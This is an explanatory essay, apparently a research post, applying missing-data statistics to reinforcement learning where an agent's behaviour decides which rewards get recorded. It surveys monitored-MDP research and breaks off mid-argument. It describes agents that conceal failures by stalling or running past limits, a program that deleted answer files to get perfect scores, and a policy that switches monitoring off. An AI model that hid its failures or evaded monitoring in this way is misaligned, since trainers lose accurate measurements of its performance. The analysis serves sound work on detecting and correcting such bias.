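# Reward signals that agents can make go missing, and what missing-data statistics says about them

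## Rewards that never get recorded

Reinforcement learning trains software, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent attempts a task, and the trainer (the people and programs that run the training) scores the attempt with a number called the reward. The trainer then adjusts the agent to make high-scoring behaviour more common. In real training runs, some attempts never get a score, perhaps because the agent ran past a length limit before giving an answer or because the grading program crashed, though most introductions to the subject assume that every attempt is scored. These gaps often aren't random, because the agent's own behaviour helps determine where they occur. Random gaps would only leave the trainer with less data. Statisticians have studied the general problem, which they call missing data, for half a century, mainly for surveys and medical studies.

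A policy is the rule, with adjustable parameters, that an agent uses to pick its actions. Suppose policies A and B each make 1,000 attempts at a task (papers also call an attempt a rollout, a trajectory or an episode). Policy A succeeds 600 times, and the trainer scores every attempt. Policy B succeeds 500 times, but the trainer scores only 600 of its attempts, 480 successes and 120 failures. The other 400 have no recorded score.

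| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, scored | 600 | 480 |
| Failures, scored | 400 | 120 |
| Successes, unscored | 0 | 20 |
| Failures, unscored | 0 | 380 |
| Success rate if the trainer drops unscored attempts | 60% | 80% |
| Success rate if unscored attempts count as failures | 60% | 48% |
| Success rate if unscored attempts count as successes | 60% | 88% |
| True success rate | 60% | 50% |

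The trainer has the scored rows and a count of blanks, and must decide how to treat the blanks. If they are dropped, B appears to succeed 80% of the time (480 out of 600) and to beat A by 20 points. Counting them as successes widens that lead to 28 points. Counting them as failures puts B at 48% and correctly ranks it behind A.

Counting blanks as failures looks good here only because 95% of B's blanks really are failures. If a faulty server had lost 400 of B's scores at random, about 300 successes would remain on record, and the same rule would give B a success rate of 30%.

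### What training does with the scores

A training update depends on comparing the rewards of different attempts. In one common form, the trainer averages the rewards from a group of attempts, then changes the policy's parameters to make actions in above-average attempts more probable and actions in below-average attempts less probable. Over thousands of updates, small differences in reward add up to large differences in behaviour.

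Suppose a single agent makes 1,000 attempts in A's manner and 1,000 in B's, and the trainer drops the blanks. The 1,600 scored attempts include 1,080 successes, an average of 67.5%. Scored attempts in B's manner average 12.5 points above that and those in A's manner 7.5 points below it, so the update makes B's manner more frequent. If training continues until the agent works only in B's manner, the recorded success rate rises from 67.5% to 80% while the true rate falls from 55% to 50%. This happens even if the agent knows nothing about the blanks, as long as it sometimes works in B's manner and those attempts have higher recorded scores.

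*Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) surveys ways to collect attempts more efficiently. It includes a question that is useful for cases like this one: does the update still estimate the right direction for the intended objective, or does it optimize a different objective? According to the survey, when trainers select completed attempts by their rewards, the retained set no longer represents what the policy does, and the update can be biased. In the example, the selection came from B's behaviour rather than from a trainer.

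### The missingness mechanism

The true reward, R, is the score an attempt has or would have had, here 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The observation indicator, O, is 1 if the pipeline recorded the reward and 0 if it did not. All 1,000 of B's attempts have an R, but 400 of them have O = 0.

R is easy to interpret for some blanks. If the grader crashed on a finished answer, someone can repair the grader and run it again. R is harder to interpret for an attempt cut off halfway, because the score it "would have had" could mean the score of the unfinished work or the score the agent would have reached with more time. Either can serve as R if the trainer uses it consistently.

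The missingness mechanism is the probability that a reward is recorded, as a function of everything it depends on. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, write it for a single step as P(O = 1 | S, A, R), where S is the state the agent is in and A the action it takes. For whole attempts in the example, the reward alone will do:

P(O = 1 | R = 1) = 480/500 = 0.96

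P(O = 1 | R = 0) = 120/500 = 0.24

A success is four times as likely as a failure to get a score. The trainer's records don't show the probability of a score for either outcome, because calculating it requires knowing how many unscored attempts succeeded or failed. Wei and colleagues also define the logged reward as O times R, which is zero whenever the score is missing. An analyst who uses that column without checking the one for O will unintentionally count every missing score as a failure.

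Statisticians sort missing-data mechanisms into three classes that date back to Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), though the name of the simplest class came later.

Data are missing completely at random (MCAR) if every case has the same chance of going missing. The textbook section *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries have run out. In the running example, a server fault that wipes 40% of B's scores, regardless of their value, would leave about 300 successes and 300 failures. Dropping the blanks would then give the correct success rate of 50%, from a smaller sample.

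Data are missing at random (MAR) if the chance of going missing is the same within each group defined by the recorded data, though it can differ between groups. Suppose half of B's tasks are short and half are long, and the pipeline logs each task's length. B succeeds on 80% of the short tasks and 20% of the long ones, which again makes 500 successes. A time limit in the scoring service then loses the scores of 10% of the short attempts and 70% of the long ones, regardless of whether they succeeded. On average, 450 short attempts keep their scores, 360 of them successes, and so do 150 long attempts, 30 of them successes. The plain average of the remaining scores is 390 out of 600, or 65%, while the true rate is 50%. But the rates within each type are still 80% and 20%, and the trainer knows that the types are equally common, so weighting the two rates equally recovers the 50%. The name "missing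 at random" misleads many readers, as Mohan and Pearl (2019) acknowledge in *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data*, because the randomness holds only after conditioning on what was observed.

Everything else is missing not at random (MNAR), meaning that the chance of a blank still depends on the unrecorded value after the analyst has taken the records into account. Mohan and Pearl give the example of a school survey in which obese students are reluctant to give their weight. Wei and colleagues mention patients who skip a questionnaire because their symptoms have worsened. B, as first described, is also MNAR, because its recording probabilities are 0.96 and 0.24 and nothing else in the records explains the difference.

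The error from dropping blanks equals the share of attempts that went unscored, multiplied by the difference between the average reward of scored and unscored attempts. For B that is 0.4 × (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.30, the whole gap between the true average of 50% and the observed 80%. The error is much smaller in a blood-pressure example from *Nonignorable missing data*, in the same textbook as the weighing scale. Readings go missing more often at low pressures, and the missing ones average 13 mmHg below the rest, but only 12.2% are missing, so the observed mean is off by just 1.6 mmHg. Knowing that data are MNAR is therefore not enough to tell how large the error is. If a run loses only 2% of its scores in the same pattern as B, the error may be small, at least until training increases that share.

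The missingness class of a crash or timeout depends on what else the trainer logged. Suppose B's failures go unscored because they run long. If the pipeline keeps the length of every attempt, successes and failures of equal length may be equally likely to get a score, in which case the mechanism is MAR given length. If the pipeline discards the lengths, the same events are MNAR.

Reinforcement learning researchers also use these three classes of missing data, but not always for rewards. *Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (2025) adapts them to an agent that cannot fully observe its surroundings, and assumes that every reward is observed. In its setting, whether a value is missing at one step can depend on a long history of earlier states, actions and rewards, which is rare in surveys.

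### Ignorability and identification

Missingness is ignorable when an analyst can leave the missing-data process out of the model without biasing the estimate. Rubin showed that this holds for likelihood-based and Bayesian inference if the data are missing at random and the parameters of the missing-data process are "distinct" from the parameters of interest, meaning roughly that the value of one set doesn't restrict the values the other can take. The second condition may not hold when the data come from an agent, because the same policy parameters influence both how often the agent succeeds and how often it gets a score.

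Even when missingness is ignorable, averaging only the recorded rewards can give a biased result. In the example with short and long tasks, the missingness was MAR, and the plain average was still 15 points too high. The trainer could leave out any model of the scoring service's time limit but had to account for task type.

Before choosing a method, an analyst needs to know whether the quantity of interest is identified, meaning that unlimited data of the recorded kind would determine its value. Consider a third policy, C, which succeeds on 800 of 1,000 attempts and loses 40% of its scores to a random server fault. On average, C's records show 480 successes, 120 failures and 400 blanks, exactly the same as B's. The proportions would still match after a million more attempts from each, even though C succeeds 80% of the time and B 50%. Without an assumption about how scores go missing, the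 counts only place the success rate between 48% and 88%, and more counts of the same kind won't narrow that range.

Mohan and Pearl call this recoverability. When a quantity is not recoverable, they write, "no algorithm, however smart, can yield a consistent estimate", meaning one that approaches the truth as the sample grows. They treat recoverability as a property of the target quantity together with the assumptions about how the data arose. So whether B's success rate is identified depends on what the trainer knows, or is willing to assume, about why scores go missing. Some quantities are recoverable even when the data are MNAR, given the right extra information.

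### How an attempt ends up without a score

An agent can leave its reward unrecorded in at least five ways.

- It can run over a limit on length, time or number of turns, so that there is no final answer to grade; *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), on training agents for research tasks, labels such attempts void and masks them, meaning that their own actions get no update.
- It can end the attempt early, before the steps that would have earned or cost it reward, and *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes a pair that reveals whether a learning algorithm has a built-in bias towards doing so.
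- It can break the grader, as in a case that Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected, where an evolved program deleted the files of correct outputs and the test function then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers.
- It can disable a sensor, like the imagined cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which earns reward for not seeing any messes and so "might simply close its eyes".
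- It can decline to ask for a score, where the set-up makes that a choice: Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that see a reward only if they pay a fee for it.

In the cases of the deleted files and the closed eyes, the missing score soon becomes a false one because a later step fills in a value.

Limits are the most ordinary of these causes, and they can affect a large part of a training run. *ScienceIDE* (2026), which turns scientific software into training tasks for agents, reports two runs in which the budget cut off 39.5% and 34.1% of attempts over the first five recorded steps, and 6.6% and 23.8% over the last five. The drop in the first run was welcome, because the agent had learned to finish in about 25 turns instead of 35. Still, the share of attempts that hit the limit changed sixfold within one run because the policy changed, whereas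 a weighing scale's failure rate does not depend on what the analyst did with the last batch of readings.

### Incentive and intention

The table shows that losing scores in B's pattern can raise an agent's recorded success rate, depending on how the trainer handles blanks, but it doesn't show that B hides its failures. Suppose a policy succeeds on 500 of 1,000 attempts with every score recorded, then loses scores in B's pattern. If the trainer drops blanks, the recorded success rate rises from 50% to 80%. If the trainer counts blanks as failures, the rate falls to 48%, because 20 of the lost scores were successes. The first rule therefore creates an incentive to lose scores in this pattern and the second a slight penalty, which can be calculated from the counts and the rule without examining the agent.

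An agent makes rewards go missing intentionally only if something in it represents how its actions affect the scoring, and it acts as it does for that reason. High scores for unscored failures are not evidence of this. The incentive alone was enough to produce the program that deleted the answer files, which came from random variation and selection. Lehman and colleagues write that evolution "lacks the foresight and intentionality of human creativity". Sometimes there may not even be an incentive. *SynPlanResearch-R1* describes small models that, after roughly 40 training steps, often collapsed into producing malformed tool calls that crashed the training, which looks more like a breakdown than a strategy that earned reward.

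B might ramble when it is lost, and so hit the length limit mostly on tasks it was going to fail, or it might predict failure and stall on purpose. Its counts fit both explanations equally well, and the correction for estimating its success rate is the same in both cases. The two kinds of agent may behave differently when the trainer changes the rule or moves the limit, because one that stalls on purpose can look for another way to keep its score from being recorded.

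## Learning when the agent chooses whether to see its reward

Policy B loses scores, by accident or by stalling, and may benefit as a result. In formal models where an agent's actions determine whether it sees its reward, agents tend instead to give up some reward in order to be scored, because a score helps them choose better later. Whether a trainer can expect the same behavior depends on who uses the score.

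### Paying to see a reward

The simplest of these models is active reinforcement learning, the pay-to-look setting that Krueger and colleagues study. At each step the agent picks an action and also decides whether to pay a query cost c to see the resulting reward. It collects the reward either way. In the basic version the agent chooses over and over among K options whose average rewards it doesn't know, and it tries to keep its regret low:

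Regret = E[ Σ (μ* − R_t + c·O_t) ]

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, R_t is the reward in round t, and O_t is 1 if the agent paid to see it. An agent that knew the best option from the start would pick it every time, never pay, and have an expected regret of zero.

The best plan is to query for some number of rounds and then never again, because an agent that declines to query has the same information in the next round and fewer rounds left in which to use a new score. If querying isn't worthwhile in one round, it won't be worthwhile later, so the hard part is deciding when to stop.

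Suppose an agent can work the way A does, which it knows succeeds 60% of the time, or a second way that succeeds either 50% of the time, like B, or 80%, like C. It gives the 80% case a probability of 0.7. The second way then has an expected success rate of 71%, and the agent should switch to A's way only if that probability falls below one third. A single failure lowers it to 0.48, and a success raises it. Neither result changes the agent's choice, so the next score has no value on its own. But two failures in a row would lower the probability to 0.27 and change the choice, and knowing the second way's true success rate would add an average of 30 successes per 1,000 attempts. A greedy rule values one score at a time, so it stops querying too early.

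An exact calculation has to consider every combination of results the agent might see, and the number of combinations grows as n^(2K) for n rounds and K options. That is about 10^48 for one of the paper's tests, which has six options and 10,000 rounds. Many algorithms explore by being optimistic about uncertain options, but that doesn't help here, because taking an action and looking at its reward always appears worse, by exactly c, than taking the same action without looking. Rating each option separately also fails, because the choice between two options can depend on a third.

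Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb instead. The agent estimates how many queries it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best, and queries only if the total cost of doing so is below a set multiple of the regret it expects from committing now. In simulations with query costs of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the best competing method, but it held up better when the cost changed.

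When an agent has to query to see its rewards, even a good algorithm's worst-case regret grows as n^(2/3), compared with n^(1/2) when the agent sees rewards automatically. This is because each query carries the full penalty, even when the agent is comparing two options that are almost equally good. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, proves a bound with the same growth rate, up to a logarithmic factor, for a broader setting in which the agent has to estimate its reward by running an experiment, which can take time or do damage. In one of Kosoy's illustrations, an agent shapes scrap metal inside a shuttered box, and opening the shutter to check the result ruins it.

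### The monitored Markov decision process

In active reinforcement learning, the agent can always see a reward by accepting a penalty. *Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its setting, the agent may have no direct way to ask to see the reward, its requests may fail, and its chance of seeing a reward may depend on its earlier actions.

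In a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. The monitored version joins two of these processes: the environment, which is the task itself, and the monitor, which determines what the agent sees of its rewards. For a household robot, the environment state might describe the dishes and the floor, and the monitor state might be whether the owner is home. Each step runs as follows.

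1. The agent observes both states and picks a joint action, such as washing a dish (the environment action) and asking the owner to watch (the monitor action).
2. The environment generates the true reward R, which depends only on the environment's state and action.
3. The monitor returns either a number or the symbol ⊥, which stands for "unobservable reward" and corresponds to O = 0.
4. The monitor also issues a reward of its own, M, which the agent always sees. It is often negative, as a charge for monitoring.
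5. Both states change. The monitor's next state can depend on the environment action, so an agent may be able to turn monitoring off by walking to a switch.

The agent's objective is to maximise the expected value of

Σ γ^(t−1) (R_t + M_t)

where γ, a number just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. The sum includes R_t even at steps where the agent saw only ⊥. If the robot spills water while the owner is out, the spill counts against it as much as if the owner had watched. Avoiding the owner or breaking a sensor would hide the penalty without removing it from the sum.

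### The button in the corridor

*Exploration With Partially Observable Rewards* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) uses a small example to show why learning is difficult here. An agent starts near the left end of a corridor, one step from a small coin. A large coin lies at the far right. The agent receives a coin's value even if it doesn't see the reward. It sees rewards only after pushing a button that turns monitoring on, and it loses 1 point for every step with monitoring on. Suppose the small coin is worth 1 point and the large coin 10. The optimal policy, which the agent doesn't know yet, is to walk right and leave the button alone.

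An optimistic agent starts with the same high estimate for everything it hasn't tried, and lowers an estimate when the reward is lower than expected. In this corridor it walks to the small coin, because that is nearer, and sees ⊥. Its estimate stays high, so it makes the same trip on every later attempt. Pushing the button never looks worthwhile, because the agent knows the penalty for pushing it and its estimates for both coins are already high. It earns 1 point per attempt when it could earn 10. If it made two monitored trips, one to each coin, it might take 12 steps and lose 12 points, but it would then earn 9 more points on every later attempt.

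The paper solves this by separating exploration from reward maximization. The agent counts how often it has tried each action in each state. When the lowest count is too small relative to the elapsed time, the agent goes to that state and takes that action. It pushes the button because it has rarely done so, whether or not it expects pushing to increase its reward.

### When learning converges

In their original paper, Parisi and colleagues prove that there is an algorithm that converges to an optimal policy in every monitored process with finitely many states and actions that meets three conditions. First, the agent must be able to reach every combination of environment and monitor states from every other. Second, for every environment state and action, the reward must be visible in at least one circumstance, which is close to what statisticians call positivity. Third, the monitor must be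 truthful, meaning that it always returns either the actual reward R or ⊥.

The algorithm in the proof keeps a running average of the rewards it has seen for each environment state and action, and uses that average whenever the monitor returns ⊥. The averages don't depend on the monitor's state, so a penalty the agent has seen with monitoring on still counts with monitoring off. The experiments include a 3×3 grid with a goal worth 1, penalty cells worth −10, and a button that switches monitoring on or off. The agent loses 0.2 in reward for each monitored step. The algorithm found the optimal policy in all 100 runs, after 662 steps on average, while an agent that always saw its rewards took 612. When the experimenters added random noise to the rewards, the gap widened to 11,312 steps against 5,640, because the averages then needed many more readings.

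If a reward never becomes visible, two environments that differ only in that reward produce identical records, even though the best policy may be to seek out the reward in one and avoid it in the other. Parisi and colleagues call such problems unsolvable. In Kosoy's example, one of two actions leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0. The two states look the same, so the agent can't learn from experience which action is better.

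When rewards are random, the three conditions are not enough, because the definition of a monitor lets the chance of seeing a reward depend on the reward's value. For example, policy B's rewards appear regularly and truthfully, but the running average would settle on the misleading 80%, and no other algorithm could tell B from C. The guarantee therefore also needs a version of missing at random, in which the chance of seeing a reward, given the state and the actions, doesn't depend on its value. All the monitors in the paper's experiments meet this condition.

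### Rewards that never become visible

For unsolvable problems, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, aim for a minimax-optimal policy, meaning the policy that does best in the worst environment the agent can't rule out. The agent therefore assumes that every reward it can never observe has its lowest possible value. In their example, going up leads to gold and going right leads to a snake. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. The minimax policy takes the gold. If the chest was on the left, the agent gets less than it could have, but it couldn't have learned this from any data.

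An agent can't tell at first whether a reward is never observable or just hasn't appeared yet. If it assumes the worst too early, it avoids actions whose rewards it could have seen with more effort. The paper's algorithm handles this with two kinds of episode. In "observe" episodes, the agent earns an artificial bonus for actions that might reveal a reward it has never seen. In "optimize" episodes, it assumes the worst about rewards still missing and otherwise pursues the highest return. In the version used for the experiments, observe episodes become rarer over time.

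Kazemipour and colleagues also bound the number of steps in which the algorithm follows a policy noticeably worse than the minimax-optimal one. The bound is proportional to 1/ρ, where ρ is the smallest nonzero probability of seeing a reward, so halving ρ doubles the bound. They show that essentially no algorithm can avoid this dependence.

One test of the algorithm used a grid with a treasure worth 1, gold worth 0.1, a snake worth −10 and several cells whose rewards never became visible. Over 30 runs, the algorithm learned the minimax-optimal policy even when monitoring revealed a reward only 5% of the time, though it then learned much more slowly. The earlier count-based method kept visiting the cells with invisible rewards because its random starting estimates for them never changed. The new algorithm did better on 43 of 48 benchmarks and about equally well on the other five.

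Pessimism works well on this grid because the invisible cells really are worth −10. The comparison also depends on the older method's starting values. According to the paper, that method would eventually converge too if those values were pessimistic. Neither kind of pessimism would correct the estimate for B, because the worst-case value applies only where the agent has never seen a reward, and many of B's attempts are scored.

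### Estimating unseen rewards from similar ones

A neural network can guess the reward in a state where the agent has never seen it, based on similar states, which a table of averages can't do. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, tested this with a simulated robot that waters eight plants on a 10×10 grid. The robot earns 1 point for watering a dry plant, and loses 1 for watering a wet plant and 0.2 for watering an empty patch of floor. The grid has more than 10^21 possible states, far too many for a table, so the agent trains a network on the rewards it sees and uses the network's predictions in every state.

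In one experiment the monitor covered only the left half of the room. The problem is formally unsolvable, because watering could be harmful on the right and the agent would see no difference. But the plants looked the same on both sides, and the agent watered them about equally well. The network's mean squared error on unseen rewards was 1.004 times its error on seen ones.

The experimenters then put cacti in the unmonitored half, where the agent lost a point for watering one but never saw the penalty. It watered the cacti about as often as the ordinary plants, even though its inputs distinguished the two. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call this overgeneralisation and measure it by the same error ratio, which rose above two billion. That figure exaggerates the change. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so reasonable predictions can't have a squared error above 4, and the ratio must be so large mostly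 because the fit on the monitored side is almost perfect.

Their remedy makes the agent cautious by using 500 reward networks trained from different random starting points. At each update, the method draws ten of them and improves the policy's average performance under the worst five, or under the single worst in the strictest version. Where the networks disagree, the low predictions dominate, so the agent holds back. In a test with unfamiliar plants in the unmonitored half, the ordinary agent watered one unfamiliar type about four times per episode, more often than it watered the ordinary plants in the monitored half. Compared with that agent, the cautious agents watered the unfamiliar type about a fifth as often and ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often. But the test also placed cacti in the monitored half, so it doesn't show that caution would have prevented the original mistake. Caution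 also works only if the networks disagree, and networks trained on the same scores can share an error.

### Missing for the agent, missing for the trainer

In these papers, the agent includes the rule that updates its policy. That rule receives the score, so a missing score leaves the agent less able to improve. In the training runs described earlier, the trainer supplies the update rule and the policy may never receive a score, so a missing reward is missing for the trainer. If updates use only the recorded scores, they don't penalize the policy for losing true reward when no score is recorded. The ability to choose whether the reward is seen, which leads the agents in these papers to seek information, might then lead to concealment.

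The experiments of Parisi and colleagues can be used to test this idea, because they include update rules that don't try to estimate unseen rewards. The table shows the results in a grid where the goal is worth 1, penalty cells are worth −10, and the agent can ask for monitoring at a penalty of 0.2 per step.

| How the update treats ⊥ | What the learned policy does |
|---|---|
| Uses an estimate from seen rewards | Avoids penalties, reaches the goal, never asks for monitoring |
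| Counts it as −10 | Always asks for monitoring |
| Counts it as 0 | Crosses penalty cells unmonitored, asks only when reaching the goal |
| Counts it as 1 | Never asks, never goes to the goal |
| Skips the update, starting values −10 or 0 | Reaches the goal, asks at every step |
| Skips the update, starting value 1 | Never asks, moves at random |

In the rows with a fixed value, the update counts a missing reward as v, so it credits the policy with v for an unmonitored step and R − 0.2 for a monitored one. Hiding a reward therefore earns the policy more credit whenever R is less than v + 0.2. With v = 0, this is true of the penalties but not the goal reward, and with v = 1 it is true of every reward. In the version with a button and v = 1, the policy went to the button to turn monitoring off, then wandered without ever going to the goal.

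Updates that ignore the true value of unseen rewards can therefore lead to concealment, but they do not always. When blanks count as −10, the policy asks for monitoring constantly, even though its update ignores those true values just as the hiding policy's does. Mohammedalamen and Bowling also found no general avoidance of monitoring when they tried two of these rules with neural networks. Counting blanks as 0 led the robot to ask for monitoring all the time, and skipping the update led it to ask when watering.

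Skipping the update seems harmless in most of these results, whereas dropping blanks made B look better than A. The two cases differ in what determines whether a reward is recorded. In the grid, the agent asks for monitoring before the reward arrives, and the algorithm keeps separate estimates for the same move with and without monitoring, so the monitored estimate reflects good and bad rewards alike. Whether B's reward is recorded depends on how the attempt turns out, and all of B's attempts share one estimate, so that estimate is biased towards successes.

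In the grid, a trainer can remove the incentive to hide by filling in missing rewards with estimates from observed ones, as in the table's first row, without the policy needing a preference for being scored. This works because a cell's reward is the same whether or not the agent is monitored. But a reward model trained on B's scored attempts, with no other information, would estimate an 80% success rate for the unscored attempts, when only 5% of them are successes.

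## The identification assumptions an agent can break

The reward model goes wrong on B's blanks because it assumes that unscored attempts would have earned the same rewards as scored attempts with similar records. This is the missing-at-random assumption. Standard corrections usually combine it with three others, and an agent in training can break all four. The other three are that the parameters behind the outcomes are distinct from those behind the blanks, that every kind of attempt has some chance of being scored, and that the missingness mechanism doesn't change between when the trainer estimates it and when the trainer uses the estimate.

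### Missing at random

Let X stand for everything the trainer has recorded about an attempt except its reward. Rewards are missing at random given X if

P(O = 1 | X, R) = P(O = 1 | X)

This means that among attempts with the same records, good and bad ones are equally likely to get a score. The trainer can then correct for the missing scores by weighting, as in the example with short and long tasks. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result in *Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data*. Under this assumption, a standard method for estimating a policy's value from logged data still converges to the true value when it leaves out the missing steps.

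*What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two meanings of the term. "Realised" missing at random concerns only the pattern of missing values that occurred, while "everywhere" missing at random concerns every pattern that could have occurred. If B happened to get all its scores in one batch, that batch would meet the realised condition because it would have no missing values. A trainer who applies the same correction to thousands of batches needs the everywhere condition.

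An agent breaks the assumption when it acts on information that the trainer doesn't record. Suppose that partway through each attempt, B predicts whether it will succeed, and is right 95% of the time. B finishes when it expects to succeed, but runs past the length limit 80% of the time when it expects to fail.

| | B expects success | B expects failure |
|---|---|---|
| Successes, scored | 475 | 5 |
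| Failures, scored | 25 | 95 |
| Successes, unscored | 0 | 20 |
| Failures, unscored | 0 | 380 |

The rows add up to B's usual counts. Among the attempts that B expects to fail, 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures get a score, so the rewards are missing at random given the forecast. A trainer who had the forecasts would see success rates of 95% and 5% in two equally common groups and correctly estimate 50%. A trainer who lacked them and dropped the attempts without scores would get the usual 80%.

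Confusion that makes the agent both ramble and fail would have the same effect as a forecast. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in working out experts' goals from their recorded actions. If the experts also used information missing from the dataset, they can act differently in two situations with identical records.

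Logging the forecast would restore the assumption, but logging an approximation of it may not help much. Suppose the trainer asks B to state its confidence, and the answer matches the real forecast 80% of the time, regardless of how the attempt turns out. Grouping attempts by the stated answer gives success rates of 91% and 55% among the scored attempts, and an overall estimate of 73%. The error falls only from 30 points to 23, because each group still mixes attempts that B expected to succeed with ones it expected to fail.

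### Distinct parameters

Rubin's second condition for ignoring the missingness mechanism concerns the parameters of two models. Call the parameters that govern the outcomes θ and those that govern the blanks φ. They are distinct if every possible value of θ can occur with every possible value of φ, or in symbols, if the set of possible pairs is the full product Θ × Φ. Bayesian analysis also requires that the analyst's prior beliefs about the two are independent. If the data are missing at random as well, the likelihood, which measures how well the parameters fit the data, splits into two factors:

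L(θ, φ) = L₁(φ) × L₂(θ)

The analyst can then estimate θ from the second factor and never needs a model of the blanks.

For an agent, θ and φ are both functions of the policy's weights w, so the agent can produce only some of the pairs in Θ × Φ.

A failure of distinctness does little harm to estimation. Galati (2018) argues in *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* that distinctness depends on whether the analyst has a relationship between θ and φ to impose on the estimate. A trainer who can't write down how the agent's weights relate success rates to recording rates has no such relationship to impose. Ignoring a real relationship loses some information, but it doesn't bias the likelihood estimate if the data are missing at random.

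The shared weights matter more when the trainer uses the scores to improve the policy. If the trainer drops blanks, then

recorded odds of success = true odds × k, where k = P(O = 1 | R = 1) / P(O = 1 | R = 0)

For B, the true odds are 1 to 1 and k is 0.96/0.24 = 4, so the recorded odds are 4 to 1, a recorded success rate of 80%. An update could raise the recorded odds to 8 to 1, or 89%, in two ways. It could double the true odds, which would raise the true success rate to 67%, or it could halve the chance that a failure gets a score, which would leave the true rate at 50%. Each training update can change both θ and φ, which a survey analyst only estimates.

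*Missingness-MDPs* (Wendland, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap between estimating and choosing. It studies agents that sometimes can't see part of their surroundings, such as a doctor whose patient's heart-rate reading is missing. If readings are missing at random, the doctor can update beliefs about the patient without knowing the probabilities of readings going missing, because they cancel out. But the doctor needs those probabilities to work out the best treatment policy, since the policy depends on what information is likely to arrive later. The results cover missing observations of the state, not missing rewards, and assume a fixed missingness mechanism.

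A trainer could remove φ's dependence on w by giving control of scoring to something the policy can't influence. For example, a random number generator could choose which attempts to score, as long as the agent couldn't block the scoring.

### Positivity

Positivity requires P(O = 1 | X) to be above zero for every kind of attempt that occurs. Wei and colleagues need a stronger version because their rewards are missing not at random. In their version, the chance of a score must lie strictly between 0 and 1 for every state, action and reward. Mohan and Pearl say such a condition is needed because, if some combination of variables never appears unmasked, its masked values could be anything.

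Inverse probability weighting, a standard correction, shows what happens as positivity begins to fail. Each scored attempt gets a weight of 1 divided by its chance of being scored, so it also stands in for similar attempts that went unscored. If the trainer somehow knew B's mechanism, each scored success would get a weight of 1/0.96, or about 1.04, and each scored failure 1/0.24, or about 4.17. The 480 scored successes would then count as 500, and so would the 120 scored failures, which gives the correct success rate of 50%.

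If further training lowers a failure's chance of getting a score to 0.01, only 5 of 500 failures would get one on average, each with a weight of 1/0.01 = 100. The number of scored failures would typically vary between about 3 and 7 from batch to batch, so the weighted count of failures would vary between about 300 and 700. In roughly one batch in 150, no failure would get a score, and the weighted count would be zero.

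To estimate only the success rate, the trainer could avoid the large weights by dividing the 480 scored successes by 0.96 and then by the 1,000 attempts. But for a training update, the trainer also needs to learn which actions lead to failure. With weights of 100, anything the five failures have in common, even by accident, would strongly affect the update.

Ordinary training can push the probability down this far. When the trainer masks blanks, scored failures score below the average, so the update makes them rarer, while unscored failures get no update of their own. B starts with 120 scored failures and 380 unscored ones. If training halved the number of scored failures and left the unscored ones alone, the probability that a failure is scored would fall from 0.24 to 60/440, or 0.14. Five halvings would bring it to about 0.01. Real updates are less selective, since what the agent learns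 from scored failures may also make unscored ones rarer, but the two need not decline together.

A probability can be above zero and still too small to be useful, so many methods need strict overlap, meaning that the probability stays at least some fixed distance η from both 0 and 1. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) examine this condition for studies that compare treated and untreated people in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. These probabilities appear in the denominator of a formula for the lowest variance a broad class of estimators can achieve, so without strict overlap that variance can grow without limit. For an average reward, only the distance from 0 matters, because an attempt that is certain to get a score causes no difficulty.

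A trainer can restore positivity by scoring a random sample of the attempts that would otherwise go unscored. Trimming, which means discarding the kinds of attempt that rarely get a score, also makes the weights manageable. But the trainer would then learn only how well B does on the remaining attempts, and the problem lies with the discarded ones. Wei and colleagues avoid inverse weights by using a different estimator, but they still have to assume positivity.

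### A stable mechanism

A trainer who reuses an estimate of the missingness mechanism has to assume that P(O = 1 | X, R) is the same for the policy that produced the estimate and the policy now in training. Wei and colleagues make this assumption about the old policy that generated the data and the new policy under evaluation, which lets an analyst use the old policy's records to learn how to correct an estimate for the new one.

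Suppose the trainer recovered the scores of all B's blanks last week and so learned that B's successes were scored with probability 0.96 and its failures with probability 0.24. Updates since then have halved the second probability to 0.12 without changing B's true success rate. A new batch of 1,000 attempts contains 480 scored successes, 60 scored failures and 460 blanks. Dividing the scored counts by last week's probabilities gives 500 successes and 250 failures, for an estimated success rate of 67% when the true rate is 50%.

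In this case the trainer could notice the problem, because the weighted counts add up to 750 attempts when there were 1,000. But changes in the two probabilities can offset each other. If the probability of receiving a score had fallen to 0.48 for successes and risen to 0.36 for failures, the counts weighted with the old weights would add up to exactly 1,000 and give an estimated success rate of 25%.

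The trainer could estimate the mechanism again after every update, but it would have to recover more missing scores each time. It could instead record what directly causes the blanks. If a fixed token limit causes all of them, the probability of a score given length is 1 below the limit and 0 above it, whatever the policy. An update changes how often attempts exceed the limit, but those attempts still go unscored. The mechanism is therefore stable, but positivity fails for every attempt over the limit.

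### When the trainer keeps the whole transcript

Someone who trains language models could object that these problems come from poor record-keeping. The trainer can keep the full transcript of each attempt, including everything the agent wrote and every tool call and result. B's hidden forecast would then do no harm, because the forecast affects whether the attempt gets a score only through what B writes, and the trainer has all of that.

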